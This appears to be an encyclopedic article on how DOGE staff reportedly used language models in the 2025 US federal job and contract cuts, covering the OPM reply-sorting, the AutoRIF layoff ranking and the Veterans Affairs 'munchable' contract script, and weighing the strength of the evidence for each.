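# Use of AI tools in the 2025 United States federal workforce and contract cuts

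## What was cut in 2025, by whom, and with what kind of AI?

During 2025 the United States government lost more than a tenth of its civilian workforce and cancelled thousands of contracts and grants. President Donald Trump ordered the cuts at the start of his second term. A new body, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), pushed them forward, partly through staff it placed inside the agencies. Some of those staff used language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to help pick what to cut. They used off-the-shelf, general-purpose models that had not been trained for the task.

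A contract buys goods or services for the government, while a grant pays for someone else's work that serves a public purpose, such as a historian's book. Flagging a contract or grant marks it as a candidate for cutting. Termination, which formally ends it, is a separate step.

### DOGE and its people

DOGE was part of the Executive Office of the President, not a cabinet department. Trump created it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). The order renamed an existing technology office, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service and set up a temporary organisation within it, due to end on 4 July 2026. It gave every agency head 30 days to form a DOGE Team of at least four employees, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer.

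According to Trump, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, led the effort, though a White House official said his post was senior adviser to the president. He left in May 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, later tried to establish who else had worked for DOGE. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) lists 206 people who held posts in the Executive Office between January 2025 and January 2026, including some on loan to other agencies. The total number of people who worked for DOGE is higher, because GAO left out team members who worked only inside an agency. By late July 2026, ten agencies had not supplied the information GAO wanted. One was the Department of Veterans Affairs, where DOGE's best-documented contract tool ran.

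Two older agencies gave DOGE much of its reach. One was the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which acts as the federal workforce's human resources department. On 22 February 2025, OPM sent about 2.3 million workers an email headed "What did you do last week?", which asked them to list five accomplishments by the end of Monday. Musk posted that he would treat silence as resignation, but the email contained no such threat, as Braun noted in *Federal agencies pushing back against Elon Musk job cuts*.

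The General Services Administration (GSA), which leases offices and arranges purchases for other agencies, also formally employed people who worked for DOGE. Two of them, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, were political appointees at GSA who reviewed grants for DOGE at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). They belonged to a "Small Agencies Team" that was based at GSA and sent its members to one small agency after another. Neither had previous experience in government or grant administration, according to federal judge Colleen McMahon in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

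### The orders that created the work

Three more orders set the tasks. On his first day Trump also signed Executive Order 14151, *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing* (2025). It gave agencies 60 days to end, as far as the law allowed, their diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) offices and positions and all "equity-related" grants and contracts. The order contains no working definition of either term, so whoever sorted the grants had to supply one.

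Order 14210, *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025), followed on 11 February. It required agency heads to prepare large-scale reductions in force, the federal layoff procedure, which ranks employees by factors fixed in law and regulation. It told them to start with offices doing work that no statute requires. This priority depends on what an office does and includes no test of how well any individual in it works. The order also called for a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left.

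The most important order for contracts and grants was Executive Order 14222 of 26 February, *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025). It required each agency head to review all existing "covered" contracts and grants and, where appropriate and lawful, end or change them to cut spending or advance the administration's policies. Agency heads had 30 days, until 28 March. The order exempted law enforcement, the military, immigration enforcement and some other areas.

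None of the four orders mentions artificial intelligence, but the number of contracts and the short deadline made automated sorting attractive. The Department of Homeland Security alone had more than 17,000 contracts to review, according to GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*. At ten minutes each, which is very little time for a document that may run to dozens of pages, a DOGE Team of four would have needed almost 90 working days, and the order allowed 22. A language model can process a contract in seconds, and one engineer can run it over a whole spreadsheet.

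The deadline did not require anyone to use an AI tool. Homeland Security had its component agencies sort their own contracts into "mission critical", "mission essential" and "other", and recommend what to do with each.

### Advising an agency head and deciding for one

On paper, DOGE's role was advisory. Its team leads were to "advise" agency heads, and Order 14222 required the agency head to conduct the review "in consultation with" the team lead. Order 14210 came closest to giving DOGE the power to decide. It barred an agency from filling a career vacancy that the team lead thought should stay empty, unless the agency head decided it should be filled.

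Practice varied considerably between agencies. GSA and DOGE staff sent Homeland Security lists of contracts for possible termination, and the department's components checked which ones their missions needed. From late March, the deputy secretary's office had to approve every termination. GAO counted 438 contracts that the department ended, wholly or in part, between January and September 2025. The department said only about 15 terminations resulted from the GSA and DOGE lists.

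Judge McMahon concluded from undisputed evidence that DOGE officials had decisive authority over which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to end, and that no statute gave them that authority.

An AI model's flag has far more influence when the person running the model also draws up the final list of cuts than when it goes as advice to an official who knows the program and is free to reject it.

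### The size of the cuts

Published figures for the workforce cuts differ partly because only some subtract new hires. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 people left 22 large agencies during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. Their combined workforce fell by nearly 256,000, or more than 11 percent, between December 2024 and January 2026. The losses ranged from about 1 percent at Homeland Security to over 45 percent at the Department of Education. Political Wire's *Nearly 1 in 5 Federal Workers Left Under Trump* (2026) quotes a larger figure from the Washington Post, about one worker in five. That figure covers departures since January 2025 and does not subtract new hires.

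Most of the people who left did so voluntarily, as OPM's records define it, Fox Business reported in *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce*. Many had accepted the "fork in the road", an offer to resign early in 2025 and stay on the payroll until 30 September. When that pay ended, 162,000 people left the payroll in October, most of them through the offer, according to Axios' *Charted* (2026). This limits the effect any AI tool could have had on the workforce, since nobody needed a model to select people who resigned. By 2026 departures had returned to about their usual rate, though Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found that hiring was still about a quarter below normal.

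The main record of the contract and grant cuts is DOGE's own website, the "Wall of Receipts". In July 2026, DOGE listed 13,440 contracts, 15,887 grants and 264 leases there as terminated and claimed $110 billion in savings from them. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) reports that almost 2,000 of the listed contracts were never terminated. DOGE had reported 92 percent of the grants and 65 percent of the contracts by April 2025, within about two months of Order 14222. The list does not separate items that a model flagged from items that people chose unaided.

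The main dates are these:

- **20 January 2025:** Trump signs Orders 14158 (DOGE) and 14151 (DEI).
- **11 February:** Order 14210 sets the workforce cuts in motion.
- **17 February:** DOGE begins posting claimed savings on the Wall of Receipts.
- **22 February:** OPM sends the "What did you do last week?" email.
- **26 February:** Order 14222 starts the 30-day review of contracts and grants.
- **12 March:** Fox and Cavanaugh first meet the leaders of the humanities endowment.
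- **1–3 April:** Termination notices go out for more than 1,400 humanities grants.
- **May:** Musk leaves the government.
- **3 October:** The last termination on DOGE's list takes effect, by the dates in CBS News' *DOGE says it has canceled thousands of federal contracts, grants and leases*.
- **1 January 2026:** DOGE updates the Wall of Receipts for the last time.
- **4 July 2026:** The temporary organisation expires, and an official DOGE account announces that the formal mission is over. The order has no end date for the wider US DOGE Service.

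### How a language model classifies a document

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment of a word at a time. The continuation depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its maker adjusts during training on very large amounts of text. To classify a document, a user puts it in a prompt, the instructions and text given to the model, along with a question. For each humanities grant, Fox asked whether the description related "at all to DEI" and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. A few lines of code can repeat the question for every row of a spreadsheet.

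The model can draw only on the prompt and what it learned in training. If the prompt contains only a short summary of a project, the application, the budget and the expert reviews don't affect the answer. Fox supplied no definition of DEI, so the result depended on what the model had learned to associate with the term.

The answer is also generated text, with no separate measurement behind it. When a prompt demands the verdict first, the model writes "yes" or "no" and then an explanation that fits. The explanation may be sensible, but it does not record how the model reached the verdict. The same process can produce invented details, which engineers call hallucinations. If a prompt asks for a contract's total value and the pasted pages do not contain it, the model may give a figure anyway, stated as confidently as a correct one.

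"Static" means that the model's weights do not change while it is in use, so correcting a mistake has no lasting effect on it. If a reviewer notices that the model has mislabelled the twelfth grant in a list, the model will still process the thirteenth in the same way unless somebody rewrites the prompt. A junior grants officer would probably remember the correction. A static model can also give different answers to the same question about the same document, because most chatbots choose among likely continuations partly at random.

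Fox also used a keyword search, a much simpler tool, before he turned to ChatGPT. His list of "Detection Codes" included "Tribal", "Melting Pot" and "Gay". A keyword search only matches strings of letters, so it will miss a project that avoids the listed words and will flag "private equity" when the user meant racial equity. But it gives the same result every time, and anyone can see which word triggered the flag. A language model can detect a theme that the text never names and can distinguish the two kinds of equity. However, there is no word list to inspect, and the explanation it generates may not be the real reason for the flag.

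### How good the evidence is

The evidence for the reported uses of AI varies greatly in strength. The humanities grant cuts are documented in a court record that includes sworn testimony, emails and the spreadsheets themselves, which lawyers for both sides have had the chance to contest. Published code, as in the Veterans Affairs case, shows exactly what a model was told to do, but not what officials then did with the output. A named witness can describe some of what officials did, and others can question that account. Reports from anonymous sources may well be right, but outsiders cannot check them, and a source who describes a plan may never learn whether anyone carried it out.

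| Reported use | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling humanities grants with ChatGPT | Court record | How much the labels, as opposed to the officials' own views, decided the outcome |
| Flagging contracts at Veterans Affairs | Published code and a named witness | Which terminations followed from a flag |
| Analysing employees' replies to the OPM email | Anonymous sources | Whether it happened as described, and whether anyone lost a job through it |
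| Searching Department of Education data for spending to cut | Anonymous sources | What the model received, and what officials did with its output |

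## Did AI read employees' replies or choose who was dismissed?

A language model probably read some of the replies that federal employees sent to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in 2025. Nobody has publicly traced a dismissal to a model's output. Most of the people who left had resigned, and agencies could select the others without AI by using start dates and personnel codes.

News reports of AI use concern two mass emails, layoff software much older than ChatGPT, and alleged monitoring of staff messages at one agency. Later commentary often conflates these cases, although the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

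### How OPM collected the replies

OPM gained the ability to email the whole federal workforce only in January 2025. Its new leaders arrived on 20 January and sent every employee a test message four days later. A second test followed on 26 January, the "Fork in the Road" resignation offer on 28 January, and the request for five accomplishments on 22 February. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a group that tracks government appointees, says Riccardo Biasini managed the email system. He was a DOGE engineer who had worked for several of Musk's companies.

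The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025) gives the most detailed first-hand description of the system. In this makeshift arrangement, OPM exported names and email addresses from its personnel database into a simple table and emailed the table to a specialist, who added it to a Python script. Scripts on the specialist's workstation sent the messages and analysed the replies.

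So software of some kind did process the replies, but the auditors don't name a language model, and a script that "analyses" email might only count who has answered. The auditors had trouble finding out more. An OPM official repeatedly interrupted the first demonstration of the system and kept the specialist from answering questions, and another official interrupted the second. OPM missed the deadline for all eight of the auditors' written requests and gave incomplete answers to six. It attributed some of the delay to new staff and a change in the type of review.

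### The resignation offer and Llama 2

The better-supported report of AI use concerns replies to the "Fork in the Road" offer. WIRED, a technology magazine, reported from documents that DOGE staff at OPM had used Llama 2, a downloadable language model that Meta released in 2023, to sort them. DOGE ran the model locally, according to Mezha's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*. That means the model ran on a machine under DOGE's control, and the replies were not sent over the internet to an AI company. Many had assumed that DOGE would use Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI.

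A downloaded model would suit the set-up that the auditors saw. The smallest version of Llama 2 can run on a good laptop, and a Python script can pass it emails one at a time. Meta had released better models by January 2025, but the task was easy because employees who wanted the offer only had to reply with the word "resign".

A keyword search could have identified the replies of everyone who followed that instruction. But it would have wrongly counted "I will never resign" as an acceptance, along with a question about what happens to health insurance if someone resigns in March. A language model can usually tell such messages from an acceptance. The prompt DOGE used is not public, so it is unclear whether the model did more than separate acceptances from everything else.

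About 75,000 people took the resignation offer in its first round, according to *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, an NBC News report republished by NBC Bay Area. Employees decided for themselves whether to resign, and the model at most recorded their decisions. If it had misfiled 1 percent of those acceptances, 750 people would have been affected. That would have caused real trouble, but employees had every reason to speak up if their acceptance went missing or they were wrongly listed as leaving.

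WIRED's report is fairly strong evidence because it is based on documents, and it is consistent with the auditors' description of scripts that analysed replies. It is weaker evidence than the court record on the humanities grants.

WIRED did not establish that DOGE used Llama 2 on the later "five things" emails. ITC.ua, summarising the same reporting, notes that there was no evidence of it, though some employees suspected that DOGE had reused the code. Reusing it would have been easy, since a script that reads one set of replies needs little more than a new prompt to read another. A Tech Policy Press article nevertheless attributes to WIRED the claim that Llama 2 classified the weekly lists of accomplishments.

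### The plan to judge jobs from five bullet points

On 24 February 2025, the first deadline for replying to the "five things" emails, NBC News reported that the replies were expected to go into a language model, which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". NBC cited three unnamed sources with knowledge of the system, who also said the email told people not to send links or attachments because of this plan.

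That detail makes the account somewhat more believable, since it explains an instruction in the email. But an office about to receive more than a million messages has good security reasons to refuse links and attachments anyway. The sources were also describing something that had not happened yet. OPM did not immediately answer when NBC News asked whether people would review the replies, and the White House declined to comment.

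Musk denied that the exercise needed a language model. When the investor Garry Tan suggested online that such models had changed the nature of management, Musk replied that the email was "basically a check to see if the employee had a pulse", The Independent reported. On this account, the content of a reply hardly mattered. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Musk had created algorithms "constantly crawling through the data", which NBC News took as apparent confirmation of the AI reports. However, Johnson was talking about DOGE's work inside the agencies in general and did not mention the replies.

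Musk's threats also went further than OPM's policy. He wrote that employees who failed to respond a second time would lose their jobs, and Trump said that people who did not answer were "sort of semi-fired" or fired. But according to a Justice Department email to its staff, OPM told agency personnel chiefs that replying was voluntary and that silence did not count as resignation.

The replies would have been a poor basis for judging whether a job was needed. The FBI, the State Department and the Defense Department were among those that told staff not to respond, while the Transportation Department told its employees to answer. The Department of Health and Human Services first told people to reply, then passed on OPM's change of policy and warned that "malign foreign actors" might read what they wrote. Some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent their staff model answers.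 Megerian, Gomez Licon and Lee (2025) reported in *Federal workers start to get a new email demanding their accomplishments* that, by the White House's count, fewer than half of recipients had responded to the first message.

A model given these replies would have had no answer from most employees and borrowed wording from some of the rest. Five bullet points do not show whether a statute requires the work, how many colleagues do the same job or what would happen if it stopped. A language model would return a verdict even on a reply that could describe almost any office job, such as "attended meetings, drafted documents", which a government lawyer might write if they cannot discuss a sensitive case.

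Rep. Watson Coleman's office asked OPM, among other things, who could see the replies, whether OPM was judging them by any transparent standard, and which AI program, if any, it was using.

In the summer of 2025, Scott Kupor, who became OPM's director that July, indicated in an interview that someone had used AI to analyse the emails, but said it probably wasn't an in-depth analysis, according to FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets ‘five bullets’ emails for federal workers*. He also called the processing of the replies "very manual" and "not efficient", as Alper (2025) reported for Reuters. Both remarks could be true if software did a simple task, such as grouping or summarising messages, and people did the rest. Kupor was not at OPM in February, so he was presumably relying on what others had told him.

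His statement is the best evidence that AI was used on the "five things" replies, and it comes from a named official. It does not support the claim that a model judged whose job was necessary, for which the only evidence is still three anonymous descriptions of a plan.

OPM ended the weekly email scheme on 5 August 2025. Three days later its chief information officer, Greg Hogan, shut down the email system in a memo that the OPM Office of the Inspector General reproduced. Hogan wrote that the emails were meant to increase accountability, make employees think more about whether their work was valuable, and promote a culture based on performance. The emails could do all of that even if nobody read the replies. This fits Musk's description of a pulse check, although Hogan was writing after the scheme had ended, about a system that auditors were criticising, and had reason to describe it favourably.

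The auditors were more worried about security. Mailboxes, archives and the specialist's laptop may have held copies of the replies, and OPM shared the replies with several officials whose security clearances the auditors could not establish. OPM had no procedure to check whether employees had sent classified information. In October 2026, a federal judge ruled that OPM had unlawfully let DOGE see personnel records, which were separate from the replies, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

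### AutoRIF and the ranking of employees for layoff

In the week of the deadline for the first "five things" email, WIRED reported that DOGE engineers were modifying AutoRIF (Automated Reduction in Force), a Defense Department program that helps officials prepare layoffs. *Seems a bit DOGE-y* (Kunkler, 2025), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, described employees' fear that an algorithm would fire them. AutoRIF does contain an algorithm, in the sense of a fixed series of steps, but the program was already decades old and was built to follow the layoff rules, which require no interpretation of text.

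The law names four factors: tenure, veteran preference, length of service and performance. Under the regulations in force in 2025, an agency first put together employees of the same grade whose jobs were similar enough for them to swap places. This pool, called a competitive level, covered only one part of the organisation and usually one area. The agency then ranked the people in it as follows:

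1. **Tenure.** Permanent career staff came first. Below them were employees still working towards full career status, which normally took three years, and those on probation. People on certain time-limited appointments came last.
2. **Veteran preference.** Within each tenure group, veterans with a serious service-related disability ranked first, then other veterans who qualified for preference, then everyone else.
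3. **Length of service, adjusted for performance.** Among people still level, more years meant a higher rank. Good ratings added years: 12 for a record of "fully successful" ratings and 20 for a record of top ratings, with other records in between.

Suppose four budget analysts share a competitive level and the agency abolishes two of their posts. The names and figures here are invented.

| Rank | Employee | Tenure group | Veteran preference | Years served | Years added for ratings | Total |
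|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | Career | Yes | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | Ana | Career | No | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| 3 | Carla | Career | No | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | Dev | Not yet career | Yes | 2 | 20 | 22 |

The agency releases people from the bottom, so Dev and Carla lose their posts. Dev has top ratings and is a veteran, but tenure comes first and he has served only two years. Ben has the lowest total of the four but is the safest, because veteran preference puts him above the other career staff. Ana's ratings keep her ahead of Carla, who has served six years longer. Carla may still have a right to take a lower-graded job from someone who ranks below her, which is one reason a layoff can spread well beyond the posts an agency abolishes.

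A program can produce this ranking by sorting a table on three columns. The same records always give the same order, and Carla can check the arithmetic herself. According to Raw Story, a former government personnel official told WIRED that OPM guidance requires people to confirm the data by hand, even where an agency uses an automated system, and allows employees to examine the lists. If an official instead pasted the four files into a language model and asked who should be dismissed, the model might weigh the factors differently from one run to the next. It also might not follow the legal order unless the prompt spelled it out.

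Errors in the records can change who loses their post. If the database wrongly showed Ana's ratings as "fully successful", her total would drop to 24, and she would lose her post instead of Carla. Software that produces lists faster also gives officials more of them to check, sometimes in less time.

Reuters (2025) reported in May that DOGE had finished revising the program, which was now called the "Workforce Reshaping Tool". Four unnamed sources said it would allow much faster layoffs than the labour-intensive manual process. OPM was to demonstrate it, run user tests and begin adding agencies in the following weeks. DOGE, OPM, the White House and the Pentagon did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

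Kunkler noted in March that it was unclear how the engineers had changed the program, so an outsider cannot rule out that they added a language model. The ranking Reuters described doesn't need one, because an ordinary computer can sort such a table almost instantly. Sources told WIRED that Biasini, a DOGE engineer also connected with the email system, was involved in changing the layoff software. This overlap helps explain why employees feared that their five bullet points would be used in layoff decisions. But the ranking has no column for a score based on those replies, and nobody has shown that data passed from one system to the other.

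Officials exercise most of their discretion before the ranking begins, when they decide which posts to abolish and how wide a pool of employees will compete for the rest. If they close an entire office that forms its own pool, everyone in it loses their job and the ranking makes little difference. An official could ask a chatbot which office to close, and AutoRIF would have no record of the conversation, but no such case has been documented.

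### Choosing people by their start date

The mass dismissals of February 2025 mostly avoided this ranking. Agencies dismissed people on probation, a trial period that usually covers an employee's first year in a federal job and gives them far fewer rights to challenge a dismissal. Brookings explained that many recent hires were much easier to remove because they were still on probation when the cuts began. According to Fortune (2026), thousands of the people who left the government in 2025 were probationary.

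Suppose a fifth budget analyst, Eve, had joined eight months earlier. In a reduction in force, the agency would have had to include her in the table and apply the tenure and veteran rules to her as well. If it dismissed her as a probationer instead, it could skip the table and look only at her start date. Probation exists so that managers can judge a new employee's work. Dismissing everyone on probation leaves out that judgment, and a clerk can prepare the list in minutes with a spreadsheet filter.

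Unions and other groups that sued accused OPM of illegally ordering mass firings. OPM had issued instructions to agencies about probationary staff and reworded them during the litigation, according to FedScoop's *OPM’s Scott Kupor*. The dispute was about who ordered the dismissals. Employees were selected by their employment status, so the use of AI to choose them was not at issue.

February's layoffs also led to mistakes, as one would expect from such a crude method. NBC News reported that the administration was bringing back some staff of the Food and Drug Administration's medical devices division, which had lost dozens of people, including physicians and cybersecurity experts. The administration had already had similar trouble with nuclear safety staff. Someone who read the job descriptions carefully would probably have kept these people off the list, and a language model might have too,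 since such models readily rate phrases like "nuclear safety" as important.

### Reported monitoring at the Environmental Protection Agency

In April 2025, Reuters reported that DOGE was using AI to monitor workers' communications for hostility to Trump, and that this was already happening at the EPA. Fortune (2025) attributed the report to two unnamed people, and DOGE did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. ZME Science cited three people familiar with internal discussions at the agency, who said the tools would scan emails and Microsoft Teams chats for language critical of Trump or Musk.

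One of these people said, "We have been told they are looking for anti-Trump or anti-Musk language." The speaker was passing on a warning, which is weaker evidence than having seen the tool or one of its reports. Managers can repeat a false rumour in good faith, and an official who wants staff to keep quiet can benefit from spreading such a warning even if no tool exists.

The EPA confirmed that it was exploring AI to "optimize agency functions" but denied using it for personnel decisions. The denial covers dismissals directly but is less clear about monitoring, because an agency could scan messages without basing a personnel decision on the results. Such monitoring is technically plausible, but that shows only that DOGE could have done it. Without a document, a named witness or an example of a flagged message, the report of monitoring remains an unproven allegation.

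The EPA later dismissed employees who had criticised the administration, but the known cases can be explained without AI. *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (Wagner, 2026) describes a lawsuit by seven former employees who had signed an open "declaration of dissent". They allege that the agency chose them because they had fewer civil service protections than others, not because they had done anything wrong. If they are right, the agency used a public list of signatures and their employment status, and would not have needed software that reads private messages.

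### What it would take to trace a dismissal to a model

To show that an AI model influenced a dismissal, an investigator would need the model's output about a particular employee and evidence that an official acted on it. The court record on the humanities grants contains similar evidence, but none has become public for any federal employee.

Some of the evidence may no longer exist, because Hogan said in his August 2025 memo that he would authorise officials to dispose of all copies of the records in the email system, in line with the National Archives' rules. He argued that any records worth keeping existed elsewhere, and wrote that OPM had already used some of the system's records to create others, such as entries in personnel folders and supervisors' files. Employees had to copy their managers on each reply to the "five things" email, so a reply could have influenced how a supervisor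 saw an employee even if no AI model processed it.

Many of the replies have nonetheless survived. In 2026 a nonprofit, Citizens for Constitutional Integrity, released a first batch, according to a Business Insider report republished by Sarkari Forms. Some employees complained about the exercise, and others listed the small tasks of their day. About 2.9 million replies were still to come. Outsiders will be able to ask a language model which of these jobs the government needs, as NBC News' sources described, and compare its answers with who actually left. A match would still be weak evidence that AI chose who was dismissed without the output that OPM's scripts produced in 2025.

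## How did the Veterans Affairs contract tool work?

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a script that used an OpenAI language model to classify Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as "munchable" or not, based on their opening pages. "Munchable" was his word for a contract the department could cancel. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, which Lavingia put at the top of a list he gave to department staff.

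Most of what outsiders know about the script comes from ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, which published extracts from the prompts in June 2025 with comments from experts. Its reporters got the code from a source involved in the department's upheaval that spring. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, the source also supplied a memo on automating the selection of contracts and some results from the first runs. Lavingia had also put a version of the script on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Readers can therefore see what he asked the model, and the reporters could compare his instructions with real answers. At least some of those answers came from early runs, so later versions may have done somewhat better.

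### Cuts that came before the script

The department had been looking for contracts to cancel for weeks when Lavingia arrived. In a statement drafted for the press on 4 February 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) described its one DOGE employee as "specifically focused on identifying wasteful contracts". Later that month Secretary Doug Collins announced up to 875 cancellations in a video and promised to stop paying consultants to make PowerPoint slides and write meeting minutes. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the list included contracts for cancer care, recruiting doctors and burying veterans. The Hospitalist reported that the department reversed itself within 24 hours. On 3 March the department announced a shorter list of 585 contracts. Lavingia wrote his script on 18 March, so it cannot have selected any of them.

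In the March announcement, the department also said it had kept contracts that directly support veterans, such as one for a nurse who sees patients, and contracts for services it could not perform itself, such as third-party certification. Lavingia's prompt uses similar criteria. It gives a bedside nurse as its example of direct care, protects consultants whose work staff could not take over, exempts third-party audits, and lists making PowerPoint presentations among the tasks to cancel. He seems to have been turning an existing policy into instructions for a model, though the overlap does not show who gave him the criteria.

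### From contract file to sorted list

Lavingia joined on 17 March as an unpaid volunteer. He told PBS that he had not known exactly what the job was until the first day, when he learned he would be helping to cut contracts. He had nearly 15 years' experience as a programmer and entrepreneur, mostly at Gumroad, the small e-commerce company he founded, but no formal training in AI and no background in health care or government. He told ProPublica that he finished the first version of the script on his second day, using AI to help write it, and spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them.

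The script handled each contract in this order:

1. It took the text of the contract file and kept the first 10,000 characters.
2. It sent those characters to the model with a prompt asking for basic details, such as the contract number, the value and a description.
3. It sent the same characters again with a second prompt, which set out the criteria and asked whether the contract was munchable.
4. The model returned a verdict with a short justification.
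5. The munchable contracts went to the top of the list and the rest below them.

The 10,000-character limit was a serious flaw. ProPublica equates it to about 2,500 words, though in ordinary English prose it is closer to 1,700. The model therefore received only the first few pages of each document, which contain little more than summary information. In a federal contract, the detailed description of the work often comes after a cover form and a schedule of prices.

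According to a comment in the code, the text was cut to stay "within token limits". Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and every model has a maximum number it can handle at once. The cut puzzled the experts ProPublica consulted, because OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract. ProPublica describes the models as outdated, inexpensive and general-purpose, but does not name the versions.

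Without knowing the model version, it is hard to tell whether Lavingia had to limit the tool to 10,000 characters of each contract. Some of OpenAI's early chat models could handle only about 4,000 tokens, including the prompt and the answer, and his long instructions and the contract text would have nearly filled that. With almost any later model, he could have sent much more. Even with a 4,000-token limit, he could have processed a whole contract in several pieces, though this would have required more code and processing time.

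A second script on his GitHub page checked the department's internal memos for conflicts with Trump's executive orders, and it also used only the first 10,000 characters. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News quoted the script in a thread copied on frontpage. The limit was therefore probably not based on how much of a contract someone needs to read.

*Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary*, a blog post about the diary he published after leaving, quotes him complaining that security rules kept him from installing Python or Git, two basic programming tools, on his government laptop. The extracts from the munchable script are in Python, and ProPublica's articles do not explain where he ran it.

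### The first pass and the $34 million contracts

In the first prompt, Lavingia asked the model for ten items, including the contract number, value and description, the vendor, the contracting officer's name, the amount still to be spent, and whether the document modified an earlier contract. He told the model to write "Not found" for anything it could not find, which was a sensible precaution against invented answers.

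It did not protect him from wrong numbers that were on the page. A contract can contain several dollar figures, and the model sometimes picked one unrelated to the total. Other times, the script gave it an outdated version of the contract with a misleadingly large amount. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

ProPublica calls these values hallucinations, but many of them may be misreadings, because a model generating figures with no basis in the files would be unlikely to produce the same figure 1,100 times. Text or a template shared across the files could explain the repetition, but ProPublica does not identify one.

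Simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts would be worth about $37 billion. In March the department had valued all of its roughly 90,000 contracts at a little over $67 billion, so about 1 percent of the contracts would have accounted for more than half of the money.

The tool also didn't need a language model to find the contracts' values, since accurate figures were available in public databases such as USASpending, which records federal awards. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracting at the Treasury Department under President Obama, called the method lazy, saying it was faster but less accurate. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said Veterans Affairs staff had later corrected them.

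The wrong values probably had little effect on which contracts the model flagged, because in the published code the second prompt repeats the opening of the contract and doesn't include the details extracted in the first pass. The false figures would mainly have misled people who read the finished list, who would be much more tempted to cut a $34 million contract than a $35,000 one.

Both passes began with a system prompt in which Lavingia gave the model the role of government contract analyst and specified which kinds of service to mark as munchable. Those rules were irrelevant to the first pass, when the model only had to copy out details. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model, and that adding more of them to fix a problem can make it worse.

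### The second pass: what counted as "munchable"

The second prompt sorted contracts by how far removed they were from patient care. Level 0 was direct patient care, and Level 1 was "necessary consultants" whose work the department could not bring in-house. The model was to keep contracts at both levels. Contracts at "Level 2+", which Lavingia described as multiple layers removed from veterans' care, were munchable, as were any services that department employees could easily take over.

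These levels do not cover most of the work that keeps a hospital running. A company that launders hospital sheets or repairs X-ray machines provides neither bedside care nor consulting, so it fits neither of the protected levels. But its work is also too close to patients to count as "multiple layers" away from them. The model still had to assign such contracts to a level.

Lavingia added long lists of examples to help. Several of them pull in opposite directions:

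| Kind of work | Spare | Mark as munchable |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Maintenance of critical medical equipment | Healthcare technology management |
| Computing | Healthcare IT infrastructure that directly supports patient care | Data management; basic IT support |
| Medicines | Supply of pharmaceuticals | Managing the lifecycle of drugs and analysing their prices |
| Oversight | Audits of billing, safety and quality | Operational management reviews; backup oversight roles |
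| Outside expertise | Necessary consultants who cannot be replaced in-house | Consulting and research services |

The first row nearly contradicts itself, because "healthcare technology management" is the hospital term for looking after medical equipment. In the other rows, someone who knew the department could often tell which side a contract belonged on. The model had a few pages of text and no information about how the department worked, which contracts were essential or which federal law required.

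The tool relied heavily on the phrase "direct patient care", some form of which appeared in nearly every justification ProPublica examined. It flagged several contracts for internet service at the department's offices. In one case, its justification was that internet connectivity was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that staff could probably provide it themselves.

The first half of that reasoning follows the prompt. An office internet connection is several steps removed from a bedside nurse, so a careful human clerk applying the same rule might also have flagged the contract. The rule is at fault because it treats distance from the bedside as a sign that the department can do without something. The second half is the model's own mistake, since few organisations can easily become their own internet provider. The same lack of context led the model to flag a core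 part of the department's purchasing system.

In other cases, Lavingia's prompt gave conflicting instructions and the model applied the wrong one. The prompt listed 17 kinds of audit, survey and inspection to spare, including compliance audits of medical billing, but the model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts. It described one as essential to accurate medical records and billing, then classified it as an "administrative support function" and therefore a soft service.

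He used "soft services" to mean administrative and consulting work. His list of them has 23 entries, and some are oddly specific. One is "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services", which are terms from cancer registries, the records hospitals keep of every cancer case. Another is "Data Commons Software as a Service". These entries look as though somebody took them from particular contracts that a person had already judged expendable. If so, the model's task was partly to find more contracts like the ones people had picked. Other entries are too vague to help, such as "Non-Performing/Non-Essential Contracts", which gives the model no criteria for identifying such contracts.

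For the rule about in-house work, the prompt listed ten kinds of service as easy to take over, including call centres, video production, training and event planning. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies government use of AI, objected that many such services are cheaper to buy from outside. Moving them in-house could also draw staff away from patients. He said judging which jobs the department could do itself takes detailed knowledge of medical care, management and available staff, which the model lacked.

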